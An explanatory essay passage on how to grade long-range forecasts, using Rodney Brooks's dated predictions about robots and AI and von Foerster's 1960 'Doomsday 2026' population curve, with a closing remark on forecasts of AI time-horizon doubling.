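On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel to counter what he saw as hype. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. His reviews meet several of the conditions for a fair score, because he fixed the wording in advance and keeps scoring the same list.

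Many of the predictions give only the earliest year in which something could happen. For a robot that can find its way around almost any American home, he predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. Such predictions are wrong only if the event happens before the stated year, so the last would be correct even if affordable home robots never arrived. Predicting "no earlier than 2100" for every item would have scored at least as well so far, so a hit rate for these predictions means little unless they also give a latest date. The order of the three steps is also nearly certain, because companies rarely sell an affordable version of a product before anyone has demonstrated the technology.

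Brooks also gave a few predictions a latest date. He expected the next big thing in AI after deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027, and later said large language models fulfilled this prediction. Those models are a form of deep learning, so a stricter judge could have decided that they didn't count.

His caution about self-driving cars was justified, as many companies in 2018 were promising much faster progress than they delivered. In 2023 he wrote that he expected progress overall to be even slower than he had thought in 2018. AI's progress in coding and mathematics since then suggests that he shouldn't expect software to move as slowly. His minimum dates have mostly held, but they don't predict when cheap robots will arrive.

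### The population curve that ended in 2026

One famous date has now passed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted a curve to estimates of world population over roughly two thousand years:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 - t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, which falls in mid-November, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and the population becomes infinite. The paper was partly a provocation, and its claim was conditional on growth continuing as before. But the curve made testable predictions for every year until then. The table compares them with United Nations estimates.

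| Year | Curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion |

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", published in 1960, extrapolated past population growth and projected that the human population would become infinite on that date. The population that day was about 8.3 billion. The paper was right that the population would grow, but its date was impossible because a population can't be infinite. It forecast only one event, so it had no order to test.

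In 1990, thirty years after the forecast, the population was slightly above the curve, so someone grading the forecast then could have called it a success. But the population was already growing more slowly than the curve required. The curve's growth rate is 0.99/(2026.87 - t), where t is the year, so it keeps rising and should have reached 2.7 percent a year in 1990. The actual rate had peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and fallen to about 1.8 percent by 1990, as families around the world chose to have fewer children.

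Von Foerster and his colleagues also gave their date a margin of error of five and a half years. That margin covered uncertainty about the numbers in the formula, but the formula itself was wrong, and changing its numbers could not have accounted for the fall in birth rates.

The same check applies to forecasts in which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less time than the last. Slower curves also fit the same record, so the stronger test is whether the doubling times keep getting shorter.
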